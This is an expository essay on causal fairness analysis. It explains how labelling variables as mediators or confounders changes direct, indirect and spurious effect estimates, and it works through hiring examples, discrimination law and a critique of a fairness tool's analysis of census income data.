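# Telling mediators from confounders automatically, and removing irrelevant features, in causal fairness analysis

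## The roles a variable can play between a protected attribute and an outcome

Causal fairness analysis is the study of why decisions turn out differently for different groups of people. It considers a protected attribute X, such as sex, race or religion, and an outcome Y, such as a job offer or a risk score. The observed difference in Y between the groups is called the total variation, and different mechanisms can produce it. An employer may penalise applicants for belonging to a group (a direct effect). Group membership may change something about applicants that the employer rewards or penalises (an indirect effect). A third factor, such as family wealth, may be associated with both group membership and success (a spurious effect). Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) show in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that statistical measures of the gap cannot separate these mechanisms, however much data one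 has.

Their own analysis uses a simplified causal picture, the standard fairness model, with four groups of variables: the protected attribute X, the outcome Y, the mediators through which X affects Y, and the confounders that influence both. The analyst's data table doesn't mark these groups. It has a row per person, a column for X, a column for Y and perhaps forty others, and somebody must decide whether each of the forty is a mediator, a confounder or a column that can be removed. Usually an expert in the field does this by judgement. To see whether an algorithm could do it instead, we first need to know exactly what the labels mean.

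*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives an invented hiring example that includes most of these roles. X is an applicant's political belief, liberal or conservative, and Y is whether the employer selects the applicant. Socio-economic status influences both. Belief influences how much community service people do and where they live, and both affect selection. Belief and selection each influence whether someone becomes active in a labour union. Political belief is a better first example than sex or race because it is much easier to name a cause of it. The difficulty of naming causes of sex or race is a separate problem.

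### Causal graphs and what travels along their paths

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no directed cycles. A variable's parents are its direct causes, its ancestors are all its direct and indirect causes, and its descendants are all the variables it directly or indirectly affects. A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point, because association can travel against an arrow as well as along it.

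Whether two variables are associated can depend on which other variables the analyst holds fixed. Two variables are conditionally independent given a set of others, Z, if learning one adds nothing about the other once Z is known. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes this as P(a | b, Z) = P(a | Z) for all values of the variables. A conditional independence test checks for this in a sample.

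Three patterns can occur at the middle node of any three neighbours on a path.

In a chain, the arrows all point the same way, as in belief → community service → selection. Belief and selection are associated through community service. Comparing only applicants with the same hours of service removes this association.

In a fork, such as belief ← status → selection, the middle node is a common cause of the other two. Suppose there are 100 well-off applicants, 80 of them conservative, and 100 poor applicants, 20 of them conservative. The rest are liberal. The employer hires half of the well-off and a fifth of the poor, regardless of politics. Of the 100 conservatives, 40 + 4 = 44 get the job, compared with 10 + 16 = 26 of the 100 liberals. The gap disappears when conservatives are compared with liberals of the same status.

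Two arrows meet at a collider, as in belief → union activism ← selection. Unlike a path through a mediator or confounder, this path is closed until the middle variable is held fixed. Suppose an employer hires half of 100 liberals and half of 100 conservatives, and everyone who is liberal or gets hired becomes active in the union, while nobody else does. The union's records then contain all 100 liberals, 50 of them hired, but only the 50 conservatives who were hired. An auditor using those records would find a hiring rate of 50% for liberals and 100% for conservatives, even though the employer ignores politics. Binkyte and colleagues describe this problem for training data that come mainly from union records, where the way the data were collected conditions on activism even though nobody chose to control for it.

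It follows from the three cases that a path is closed if it contains at least one chain or fork node that the analyst holds fixed, or at least one collider that the analyst does not hold fixed. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) adds in a footnote that holding fixed a descendant of a collider also opens the path. For example, a sample of subscribers to the union's magazine would be nearly as bad as a sample of its activists. When every path between two variables is closed, they are d-separated, and the graph then implies that they are conditionally independent. Zhang and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that d-separation is equivalent to a definition based on how values propagate through the graph, which does not use probabilities.

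In both the chain and the fork, the association between the outer nodes disappears when one holds the middle node fixed. Only the collider produces a different pattern. The middle node is a mediator in the chain but a confounder in the fork, and most of the difficulty in labeling variables automatically comes from the fact that the two share a pattern.

### Mediators and confounders, exactly

A mediator is a descendant of X that is also an ancestor of Y. Community service and address are both mediators. Whether a mediator's influence is fair is a legal and moral question that independence tests cannot settle. In the hiring graph of the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), gender affects the decision through education and through the applicant's hobby. The survey treats the path through education as legitimate and the path through the hobby as unfair, because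 the hobby reveals the applicant's gender. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), a data set for auditing AI résumé screeners, similarly separates education and experience from name and address, but notes that other splits are possible.

A confounder is a variable that is not caused by X and lies on a non-causal path between X and Y. These paths begin with an arrow into X and are usually called backdoor paths. One example is belief ← status → selection.

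This definition will do for most purposes, but statisticians took a surprisingly long time to find an exact one. Traditionally, a confounder was a variable that precedes X, is associated with X, and is associated with Y among people with the same X. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder* why this fails, although it sounds right and is easy to test. Suppose parents' politics influence both an applicant's own belief and whether the applicant joined a debating club at school, while natural confidence influences both joining the club and doing well in the interview. Club membership precedes belief and is associated with both belief and selection, so it meets the traditional definition. But it is a collider on the only path it lies on, and that path is closed until someone adjusts for membership. Adjusting opens the path and creates the kind of bias it was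 supposed to remove.

Of six candidate definitions of a confounder, only one meets two requirements. Controlling for all confounders should remove confounding, and each confounder should help remove or reduce it in some context. Under that definition, a variable C that precedes X is a confounder if there is some set S of other variables preceding X such that the effect of X on Y is unconfounded given S and C together, but not given any smaller subset of them. Socio-economic status meets this definition, but the debating club does not, because any sufficient set that includes the club would still be sufficient after removing it, or after removing it along with some other variables.

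### Eight classes

A table can also contain columns that are neither mediators nor confounders. *Local Discovery by Partitioning* (Maasch, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sorts every possible column into eight classes and builds an algorithm on them. Classes 4 to 8 below add new variables to the hiring example.

| Class | Relation to X | Relation to Y, leaving aside routes through X | In the hiring example |
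|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confounders | cause | cause | socio-economic status |
| 2. Colliders | effect | effect | union activism |
| 3. Mediators | effect | cause | hours of community service |
| 4. Causes of Y unrelated to X | neither | cause | number of vacancies that month |
| 5. Instruments | cause | neither | a canvasser's chance visit before an election |
| 6. Effects of Y | neither, except through Y | effect | a staff pass |
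| 7. Side effects of X | effect | neither | a party newsletter the employer never sees |
| 8. Unconnected variables | neither | neither | last digit of the application number |

The instrument is perhaps the least familiar role. The canvasser's visit may change someone's politics and, through politics, their chance of getting a job, but it affects the hiring decision in no other way and shares no common cause with it.

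A variable can be a cause of the protected attribute X, an effect of X, or neither, and the same is true for the outcome Y, which gives nine combinations. Given that X causes Y, a variable cannot be both an effect of Y and a cause of X, because that would create a cycle. That leaves eight roles, and every variable has exactly one of them.

This count covers only single arrows. Real graphs have long paths, and a column can be connected to X in more than one way at once. Maasch and colleagues list six possibilities for a column's connection to X, and the same six for Y: no open path, an upstream path, a downstream path, a shared common cause, a common cause plus an upstream path, and a common cause plus a downstream path. Of the 36 pairings, four would create loops, and they prove that each of the other 32 belongs to a single class. The classes apply to any loop-free graph once one has chosen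 X and Y, so they add no extra assumption about the world, but identifying a column's class from data is a separate problem.

Two of the eight classes matter most for fairness analysis. *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (Maasch, Gan and colleagues) maps class 1 to the confounders of the standard fairness model and class 3 to its mediators. The model leaves out the other six classes.

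Even a correctly labeled mediator can be hard to handle. Suppose sociable people do more community service and also interview better. Community service is still in class 3, but it is now also a collider on the path belief → service ← sociability → selection. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* analyzes this structure. Isolating the direct effect of belief requires holding service fixed, which opens this path. If the table has a column for sociability, the analyst can close the path by holding sociability fixed too. Without that column, adjustment cannot cleanly isolate the direct effect.

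Classes 1 to 3 and 5 also take in proxies. A proxy of a confounder is a variable upstream or downstream of it that does not itself sit on the backdoor path. Grandparents' wealth is an upstream proxy of socio-economic status; the price of the applicant's phone, which the employer never sees, is a downstream one, a sort of noisy copy. Likewise, a thank-you letter from a charity is a downstream proxy of community service, provided the letter never reaches the employer. (In fairness writing "proxy" more often means a stand-in for the protected attribute, like the hobby above. The two uses have little to do with each other.)

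The classification treats noisy copies inconsistently. The phone's price causes neither belief nor selection, but it shares a common cause, status, with each. By the classification's table of path patterns, that makes it a collider, like the debating club, yet the same paper's appendix counts a confounder's descendant as a confounder proxy. Similarly, the thank-you letter is a collider by its paths but a mediator proxy by the appendix. The inconsistency matters because, when the data have no column for status, adjusting for the phone's price can remove some of the bias, though it is not certain to, while adjusting for the club adds some. VanderWeele and Shpitser use the term "surrogate confounder" for a variable that helps to reduce bias but cannot eliminate it, and it seems clearer to put such variables in a separate category.

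### A role belongs to a pair

These labels depend on which protected attribute X and outcome Y are chosen. Socio-economic status is a confounder when X is political belief and Y is selection. If X is the parents' occupation instead, status lies downstream of X and upstream of Y, so it is a mediator, even though the graph is unchanged. Changing the outcome can also change a variable's role. With belief as X, a staff pass is an effect of Y when Y is selection, but a mediator when Y is whether the person got into the building this morning.

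A variable's role depends on which protected attribute is being audited. Yu and colleagues put race and age in the confounder group when gender is the protected attribute X, and move gender into that group when race is X. An auditor therefore cannot reuse the labels from one audit in the next, but can reuse the causal graph, if there is one.

### What has to be true for data to bear on the labels

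So far, we have started with a known graph and derived the independences it implies. An algorithm has to infer the graph from the independences instead. This relies on three assumptions, which Binkyte and colleagues list as conditions on the causal graph.

The first is the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is unrelated to everything that is not downstream of it once its direct causes are held fixed. This implies that two variables are not associated if the graph has no open path between them. For example, if one knows an applicant's belief, status, service and address and the number of vacancies, learning about the canvasser's visit should not change the estimate of whether the applicant got the job.

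Faithfulness is the converse assumption that if two variables show no association in the data, no open path connects them. It rules out effects that cancel. The hiring example nearly violates it. In the data that Binkyte and colleagues simulate, being liberal directly lowers the chance of selection by about 0.117, but raises it by about 0.135 through extra community service and by about 0.027 through address, and the total effect is only about 0.027. With slightly different numbers the total would be zero, and an algorithm that tested for an association between belief and selection with status held fixed could conclude that no causal path connects them, although three do.

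Exact cancellation between direct and indirect effects would be an unlikely coincidence in most sciences. It is more plausible in fairness data, because an employer who adjusts a hiring process until the gap disappears deliberately creates a cancellation. Near-cancellation is enough to mislead a test on a finite sample. Among 120 evaluations of AI models scoring résumés, Yu and colleagues found six in which the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and were each statistically distinguishable from zero, but the total effect was not.

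The third assumption, called causal sufficiency, is that the table includes every common cause of any two of its variables. If we delete the column for socio-economic status from the hiring data, belief and selection stay associated whatever other variables we hold fixed. This association looks the same as an arrow from belief to selection, which would represent direct discrimination. Some newer algorithms need only a weaker version of this assumption, but every algorithm needs some assumptions. VanderWeele and Shpitser note that, under all six of their candidate definitions, whether a variable is a confounder mostly cannot be tested without experimental data or strong assumptions.

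## How the label changes the fairness verdict

The standard fairness model has four groups of variables, each shown as a box. Arrows run from the protected attribute X to the mediators W, from W to the outcome Y, and from X directly to Y. The confounders Z have arrows to W and Y. A dashed two-headed arrow between X and Z means that something unmeasured links them, though neither has to cause the other. The model assumes that no other hidden common causes connect the boxes.

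Plečko and Bareinboim prove that causal arrows between variables in the same group, such as the confounders or the mediators, make no difference to the direct, indirect and spurious effects. An analyst who labels age and nationality as confounders doesn't need to know whether one influences the other, and the same is true of education and occupation as mediators. This saves a lot of work. It also means that almost all of the analyst's causal assumptions enter the calculation when the analyst assigns each column to a group.

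### Splitting the gap

The two groups are x0 and x1, and y is the event Y = 1. Y(x1) is the outcome a person would have had if X were set to x1 and everything downstream of X could change in response. W(x0) is the value the mediators would have taken under x0. Y(x1, W(x0)) is the outcome for a person whom the employer sees as a member of x1 but whose mediators have the value they would have taken under x0. These formulas assume that it makes sense to imagine a person with a different sex or race, which is disputed.

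- The total variation is the raw gap: TV = P(y | x1) − P(y | x0).
- The total effect is the average change in the outcome if everybody moved from x0 to x1: TE = P(Y(x1) = 1) − P(Y(x0) = 1). To compute it, one compares the groups among people with the same confounders, then averages over the whole population: TE = Σ_z [P(y | x1, z) − P(y | x0, z)] P(z).
- The spurious effect is whatever part of the gap the total effect leaves over: SE = TV − TE.
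- The direct effect is the change from x0 to x1 with the mediators kept as they would be under x0: DE = P(Y(x1, W(x0)) = 1) − P(Y(x0) = 1). From data, DE = Σ_z,w [P(y | x1, z, w) − P(y | x0, z, w)] P(w | x0, z) P(z).
- The indirect effect leaves X at x0 as far as the employer can see and changes only the mediators: IE = P(Y(x0, W(x1)) = 1) − P(Y(x0) = 1). From data, IE = Σ_z,w P(y | x0, z, w) [P(w | x1, z) − P(w | x0, z)] P(z).

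The direct effect compares people who match on both the mediators and the confounders. The calculation differs for the two kinds of variable only in the weights. It weights mediators by their distribution within a group, because group membership is supposed to have produced that distribution, and confounders by their distribution in the whole population.

### One set of records, two labels

In a new version of the hiring example, X is political belief (x0 conservative, x1 liberal), Y is selection, and the only other column, V, is military service. In this invented town, 80% of conservatives and 40% of liberals have served. The employer ignores politics and hires 60% of applicants who served and 20% of those who did not. Of 100 conservatives, 48 + 4 = 52 get the job, and of 100 liberals, 24 + 12 = 36 do, so the total variation is 0.36 − 0.52 = −0.16.

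Military service (V) could plausibly be either a mediator or a confounder. It is a mediator if conservatives are more inclined to enlist, and a confounder if life in the army makes people conservative.

With V as a mediator, the direct effect is 0, because liberals and conservatives with the same service record are equally likely to get the job. The indirect effect is 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.16, which is the whole gap. If the liberals had been conservatives, more of them would have enlisted and more would have got the job.

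If V is a confounder, the same data give a total effect of 0, and the whole −0.16 is spurious. The liberals' service records were settled before their politics, so different politics would not have helped them.

Now suppose the employer also marks down liberals who served, hiring 50% of them instead of 60%. Then 20 + 12 = 32 of the 100 liberals get the job, and the gap grows to −0.20. If service is a mediator, the ten-point penalty is weighted by the share of conservatives who served, so the direct effect is −0.10 × 0.8 = −0.08. If service is a confounder, the penalty is weighted by the share of all applicants who served. That share is 0.6 when the groups are equally large, which gives a total effect of −0.06. There are no mediators left, so the direct effect is also −0.06. With service as a confounder, the effect depends on the mix of applicants. If nine in ten were conservative, it would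 be −0.076.

| | V as mediator | V as confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Employer ignores politics, gap −0.16 | direct 0, indirect −0.16, spurious 0 | direct 0, indirect 0, spurious −0.16 |
| Employer penalises liberals who served, gap −0.20 | direct −0.08, indirect −0.12, spurious 0 | direct −0.06, indirect 0, spurious −0.14 |

The −0.12 differs from the −0.16 that the formula above gives for the indirect effect here too, because service now raises a conservative's chance by 40 points but a liberal's by only 30. Liberals are 40 points less likely to have served, which lowers their chance by 16 points at the conservative rate and 12 at the liberal rate. Only −0.12 added to the direct effect gives the total effect. In general, the total effect equals the direct effect from x0 to x1 minus the indirect effect of going back from x1 to x0.

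The two direct effects, −0.08 and −0.06, differ because they average the same penalty over different people, not because the employer discriminates more under one label. Among conservatives, the direct effect of becoming liberal is −0.08 under both labels. This holds generally. For members of x0, the weight on the confounders is P(z | x0), and P(w | x0, z) P(z | x0) equals P(z, w | x0), which doesn't depend on which columns are called z and which w. When the effect is averaged this way, relabeling a column as a confounder or a mediator only moves points between the indirect and the spurious effect.

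For audits, Plečko and Bareinboim recommend a different averaging rule. It takes the mean of the change from x0 to x1 and the sign-reversed change from x1 to x0, both among members of x0, so that neither direction has priority. This gives −0.06 with service as a mediator and −0.08 with service as a confounder, the opposite order from before. The size of a direct effect therefore means little without the averaging rule, though in this example the penalty appears under every rule.

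The label also affects which follow-up questions can be answered from the data. If service is a confounder, the effect of politics among veterans is −0.10. If service is a mediator, calculating that effect requires knowing which veterans would still have enlisted had their politics been different, information that no records contain. Plečko and Bareinboim prove more generally that effects within levels of a confounder can be computed under their model, while effects among people with a particular value of a mediator usually cannot.

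Subgroup effects matter because averages can hide discrimination. In one example, a start-up favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones, so the average direct effect is zero.

Even when there is no gap between groups, labelling a variable a mediator or a confounder can determine whether an audit finds an effect. Plečko and Bareinboim describe an invented firm that hires accountants based on a test. Women outscore men of the same age, and older candidates outscore younger ones, but the female candidates are younger on average because women tend to leave the profession earlier. These differences cancel, so the firm hires men and women at the same rate. With age labelled a confounder, the audit finds an indirect effect of 14 points and an equally large spurious effect in the opposite direction.

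But one could easily argue that being a woman is part of what causes the early departures, which would make the candidates' age an effect of sex. If age is labeled a mediator, no confounders remain, so the total effect equals the total variation, which is zero. The direct and indirect effects are also zero, and the firm passes every test.

### What the parts mean in discrimination law

Plečko and Bareinboim follow the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst in building on two doctrines, disparate treatment and disparate impact, which they find in both American and European law. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute in the decision itself. One way to prove it is to show that a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have fared better. Disparate impact is the harm that a neutral-looking practice does to a group, often without intent. An employer can defend against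 a disparate impact claim on grounds of business necessity by showing that the criterion is relevant to the job.

A statistical gap alone is not enough to make a legal case. Plečko and Bareinboim cite the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* as requiring a strong causal connection between the practice and the disparity. Binkyte and colleagues describe the usual legal test as a "but-for" question of whether the person would have received a different outcome without the protected characteristic.

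The direct effect corresponds most closely to disparate treatment, and Plečko and Bareinboim treat a nonzero direct effect as evidence of it. They then look for disparate impact in the indirect and spurious effects, leaving out whatever business necessity covers. Business necessity can never cover the direct effect, but in the basic version of their procedure it can cover the mediators, the confounders, both or neither.

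Binkyte and colleagues agree with Plečko and Bareinboim that a direct effect can never be justified and that the mediator determines whether an indirect effect can be. But they think the spurious effect arises from how the data came about and should not count as discrimination. Mahajan, in *CausalFairnessInAction*, a paper on an open-source package for fairness audits, follows Plečko and Bareinboim in counting spurious effects towards disparate impact.

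How much a wrong label matters in law depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. If Binkyte and colleagues are right about spurious effects, then for the employer who prefers veterans and ignores politics, calling military service a confounder ends the case, while calling it a mediator means the employer must show that the job requires it. On the other view, the employer needs a justification either way, and the label matters only if business necessity covers one of the two categories, mediators or confounders, and not the other.

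I think the second view is safer for an auditor who is unsure of the labels. However, it can make an employer answerable for differences that the protected characteristic did not cause, which is hard to reconcile with a but-for test.

Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, while Binkyte and colleagues treat it as a mediator that an employer typically cannot use to justify a disparity. Binkyte and colleagues also discuss *Cook v. HSBC North America*, a case in which using applicants' places of residence in credit scoring favoured mostly white neighbourhoods. A reader who combined Plečko and Bareinboim's label with Binkyte and colleagues' rule about spurious effects would conclude that redlining is not discrimination, which neither paper supports.

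Researchers have also disagreed about the label in a famous real case, admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Men who applied were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Plečko and Bareinboim treat the choice of department as a mediator, while Binkyte and colleagues cite the case as one of confounding rather than actual discrimination. By the usual definitions, the choice of department has to be a mediator, since applicants make it long after their sex is settled and their sex may influence it. Whether the university should answer for the difference between departments is still an open question, and treating the choice as a confounder settles it too early.

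Labels also affect the choice among statistical fairness criteria. Statistical parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, and predictive parity requires that a prediction mean the same thing in every group. These two criteria are known to conflict, but Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, argue that they belong to one spectrum and that business necessity connects them. If an analyst specifies business necessity by whether variables are labeled confounders or mediators, any labeling mistake will therefore carry over into the choice of criterion.

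Binkyte and colleagues propose another test for algorithms, which compares the attribute's total effect on past human decisions with its total effect on the algorithm's predictions. If an algorithm copied the veteran-friendly employer exactly, both total effects would be −0.16 when service is treated as a mediator, and the algorithm would count as replicating an existing disparity. If service is treated as a confounder, both effects would be 0, and the audit would find no disparity in the employer's decisions or the algorithm's predictions.

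In their hiring simulation, being liberal had a small positive total effect on human decisions, but an effect of −0.0842 on the predictions of a model that was not given applicants' politics and relied mainly on where they lived. They classify this as a reversal. The finding depends on residence being a mediator, because if it were a confounder, its contribution would not be part of the total effect.

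### Two analyses of the same census data

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, a software prototype that computes these effects for a data set and passes the numbers to a language model, which writes a report for non-specialists. The paper tests FairMind on the Adult data, a standard benchmark from the US census, with sex as X and an income above or below $50,000 as Y. The reported effects are on the probability of a low income for women compared with men, so a positive number means women do worse.

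In Berarducci and colleagues' first example, education is the confounder and weekly working hours are the mediator. The gap is about 19 points, of which about 16 are direct. In the second example, the confounders are relationship (a person's position in the household, such as husband, wife or own child) and native country, and the mediators are hours and occupation. The gap is 0.1736, and 97% of it is spurious. Relationship accounts for 0.1685 and native country for almost nothing. The total effect is 0.0053, and the direct effect is −0.0051, which very slightly favours women. They conclude, while calling this speculative, that the disparity is mainly an artefact of confounding by relationship.

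The first result implies that most of the income gap comes directly from sex, while the second implies that sex has hardly any causal effect on income. The second example also drops education and adds three new variables, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of swapping a label. Two other analyses help to narrow down what made the difference. Mahajan decomposes the gap in a model's predictions of income on the Adult data, with education as a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim decompose the salary gap among US government employees in 2018 census data, with marital and family status among the mediators.

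| Analysis | Confounders | Mediators | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berarducci and colleagues, first example | education | hours | about 19 points | about 16 | about 3 together with spurious | see indirect |
| Berarducci and colleagues, second example | relationship, native country | hours, occupation | 17.4 points | −0.5 | 1.0 | 16.8 |
| Mahajan | country | education, occupation | 20.3 points | 16.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
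| Plečko and Bareinboim | age, race, nationality | marital and family status, education, work | $14,000 | $9,980 | $5,126 | −$1,675 |

Education is a confounder in the first row and a mediator in the third, yet the direct effect is about 16 points in both. This is what one would expect if swapping the label mostly moves points between the indirect and spurious columns, though the comparison is loose because Mahajan studies predictions and uses occupation where FairMind's first example uses hours. The second row has a different direct effect, most likely because of the relationship variable.

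A large direct effect also does not show that employers pay women less for the same work. The direct effect includes every path from sex to income that does not pass through a listed mediator. FairMind's first example does not list occupation as a mediator, so if women work in lower-paid occupations, the resulting income difference counts as direct. There is also no single decision-maker to accuse of disparate treatment, because no one person or organization set all of these incomes.

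### Husbands and wives

FairMind treats education and marital relationship as confounders when sex is the protected attribute, X. In the network it fits, arrows run from each confounder to X, which implies that being a husband helps determine whether someone is a man. The standard fairness model makes a weaker assumption, because its arrow is dashed, but it does require that X not influence the confounder. By that requirement, both of FairMind's choices seem wrong. Whether a married person is a husband or a wife depends mostly on their sex. Sex also affects how long people stay in education and what they study, and Plečko and Bareinboim's definition of the model gives educational level as an example of a mediator.

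It is harder to say what, if anything, can confound sex or race, but the relationship feature is a poor candidate. In another example, with race as the protected attribute, Berarducci and colleagues treat relationship as a mediator. If relationship is downstream of either race or sex, it is more plausibly downstream of sex.

If relationship and native country are both labelled mediators, no confounders are left, so the total effect equals the total variation by definition, without rerunning anything. The spurious share drops from 97% to zero, and the whole 17-point gap counts as causal. An auditor following Binkyte and colleagues would go from having almost nothing to investigate to investigating the entire gap, with the same columns and data.

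It is much less clear how those 17 points would divide between direct and indirect effects, because the relationship variable has a second problem. The formulas compare women and men who match on every confounder and mediator, so they must compare male husbands with female husbands, and female wives with male wives. Census data from the 1990s contain almost no female husbands or male wives, and more data of the same kind would not help much. Relabelling doesn't solve this, because estimating the direct effect requires the income of female husbands whether relationship is labelled a mediator or a confounder.

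FairMind produces a number anyway because it uses Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary person to every possible state of a variable. A combination with no real people in it therefore gets one imaginary person with a low income and one with a high income, so the estimated probability of each is one half. If about half of male husbands also had low incomes, the software would find no difference between the sexes among husbands, even though the comparison included no real women. Some of the tiny total effect in the second example may come from this smoothing.

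The total variation involves only sex and income, so it should be the same in both examples, yet it falls from about 19 points to 17.4. Smoothing could explain the drop, since splitting people by relationship, country, hours and occupation leaves many combinations empty or nearly empty. Different handling of missing entries could also contribute.

Recoding husbands and wives as "married" would avoid the worst of this problem. It would keep most of the column's information about the household while removing its information about sex. The recoding would not settle whether marriage is a mediator, but the direct effect could at least be estimated by comparing real married women with real married men, and there are plenty of both.

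FairMind performs none of these checks. The user names the outcome, the protected attribute, the mediators and the confounders, and the software accepts those roles as given. Its instructions to the language model restrict the report to the supplied variables and numbers, which guards against invented figures but does not catch a variable assigned the wrong role. Berarducci and colleagues' list of future work begins with structure-learning algorithms that would automatically tell mediators from confounders and remove irrelevant features.

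## What it means for a variable to confound race or sex

Discrimination law is more often about sex and race than about political belief. A person's sex dates from conception and their ancestry from even earlier, while most other columns in a data table describe later things, such as schooling, marriage, jobs and debts. A confounder is by definition something that X did not cause, so it isn't obvious that such a table can contain any confounders. Four competing views on this lead to different conclusions from the same records.

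### The no-causes view

The simplest view is that the causal graph has no arrow into X. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, the epidemiologists Kaufman and Cooper argued that race precedes everything researchers later measure about a person's social position and health, so in a racially stratified society all of it is downstream of race. Adjusting for income would then remove part of the effect of race rather than a bias.

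With two further conditions, this means that every column associated with X that influences Y can be labelled a mediator, so the whole gap is causal. The conditions are that X also shares no hidden cause with any column, and that nobody selected the records using an effect of X. If a column is associated with X, an open path connects them, and with nothing held fixed an open path contains no colliders. The path has to leave X along an outgoing arrow, and every later arrow must also point away from X, because otherwise two arrows would collide. The column is therefore a descendant of X, and if it influences Y, it is a mediator. Some methods for reading roles from a learned graph rely on this assumption.

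Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, show how much the assumption can change the meaning of a result. They estimate the effect of sex on income in the Adult data, adjusting for 45 other features, and find that a woman's odds of earning more than $50,000 are about 0.34 times a man's. Their method is designed to adjust for confounders, but they add in a footnote that other covariates are unlikely to cause gender or race, so the estimates probably represent direct effects rather than total effects. If so, the 0.34 figure excludes any effect of sex on income through working hours, occupation or marriage.

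The labelling rule requires that nothing in the table causes race and that race shares no cause with anything in the table. The first assumption is easy to accept, but the second is much stronger.

### The two-headed arrow

Plečko and Bareinboim's dashed two-headed arrow lets an analyst show an association without saying which historical process produced it. *Conditional Independence Tests*, a page of worked code that accompanies their framework, explains that the arrow may represent unmeasured confounders, selection bias or variation that the model leaves unexplained. An arrow in a causal graph only permits a connection, so leaving one out is a stronger assumption than drawing it, as Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*. However, the dashed arrow makes it harder for independence tests to tell a confounder from a mediator.

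Age is the easiest test case. Plečko and Bareinboim examine records from Broward County, Florida, where courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict who will reoffend. They treat race as the protected attribute, age and sex as confounders, and past offences and the current charge as mediators. They reject the hypothesis that race is independent of age and the hypothesis that race is independent of sex, both at p < 0.001. In census data, similar tests show that sex is associated with age and with race.

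A person's race doesn't change their year of birth or sex, so the rule that every column associated with X is a descendant of X fails in these records. The associations are weaker evidence for a shared history. Boys and girls are born in similar proportions in every racial group, so a link between race and sex in court records more likely reflects who gets arrested. A link between race and age could reflect both arrests and history, since immigration and birth rates can make one generation more racially mixed than another, but age is a confounder in either case.

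Birthplace is also a plausible confounder of race. The parents' ancestry influences the child's race and may also have influenced where the parents could live. For sex, there is usually no such link, but Plečko and Bareinboim mention China's one-child policy, which mainly affected cities and shifted the sex ratio towards boys. Presumably, being conceived in a city changed the chance that a child who was born would be a boy, which makes this a rare case of an arrow pointing into sex.

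Family background is harder to classify, because whether it is a confounder or a mediator depends on what counts as the protected attribute. Suppose lenders and employers treated a mother badly because of her race, which left the household poorer. Her race also influences her child's race. If only the child's race is protected, household wealth is a confounder, and any gap it produces is spurious. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) argues that the mother's race should be protected too, and more generally that the set of protected attributes should include its own ancestors in the causal graph. Household wealth is then a mediator, because it lies downstream of the mother's race.

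Plečko and Bareinboim object that this rule, called ancestral closure, requires the analyst to measure every ancestor of the protected attribute, which is rarely possible. This is a fair practical objection, but it doesn't show that treating the effects of a mother's race as spurious is morally right. Someone who is poor because of discrimination against their parents might reasonably disagree.

### Equalising something other than race

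Statisticians have a slogan, "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can manipulate a person's race, so some researchers conclude that race has no well-defined effect. VanderWeele and Robinson (2013), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, propose asking how much of a racial gap would remain if a socio-economic variable had the same distribution in both groups, rather than what would happen if people's race were different.

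For a variable V, the remaining gap is Σ_v P(y | x1, v) P(v | x0) − P(y | x0). In the earlier example of an employer who penalises liberals who served in the army, 32 of 100 liberals and 52 of 100 conservatives got the job. If liberals had served at the conservatives' rate of 80%, 40 + 4 = 44 of them would have been hired. Equalising service would close 12 points of the 20-point gap and leave 8.

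Those 8 points match the earlier direct effect among conservatives, and the calculation doesn't require a label for V. In a linear regression without interactions, the remaining gap is the coefficient on race after adjusting for V.

The calculation requires that V's effect on Y be unconfounded. If physically fit people are more likely both to enlist and to do well in interviews, sending more liberals into the army would not produce the predicted number of jobs. In a 2014 *Rejoinder* to commentaries on their article, VanderWeele and Robinson also stress that the coefficient's meaning depends on whether the analyst controls for socio-economic status early or later in life. The gap that remains after equalising childhood conditions may differ from the gap that remains after equalising adult incomes as well.

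They also consider a stronger meaning of "the effect of race", as the joint effect of skin colour, parental skin colour, genetic background and cultural context, if one could imagine changing them all. Like ancestral closure, this definition includes part of a person's family background in X.

### The constitutive objection

All three views so far treat race or sex as separate from its supposed causes and effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, think this is a mistake. Their main analogy is religion. Neither going to Mass nor being Catholic causes the other in the way that a thrown rock causes a window to break. Mass is part of what Catholicism is, which they call a constitutive relation. Similarly, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than causing it.

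The argument is about modularity, the assumption that one can change any mechanism in a causal graph while leaving the others as they were. An analyst who computes the direct effect of sex on university admission holds the choice of department fixed and assumes that "sex" still means the same thing.

To show why it might not, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This isn't discrimination in the usual sense, because attached earlobes have no social significance. Sex does, partly because people expect men and women to choose different subjects and careers, and steer them accordingly. In the graph, those choices appear as effects of sex. If they partly make sex the social category it is, then removing them also removes what made the direct effect discriminatory. The choice of department would then be neither a mediator nor a confounder,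 and the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination would lose much of its justification.

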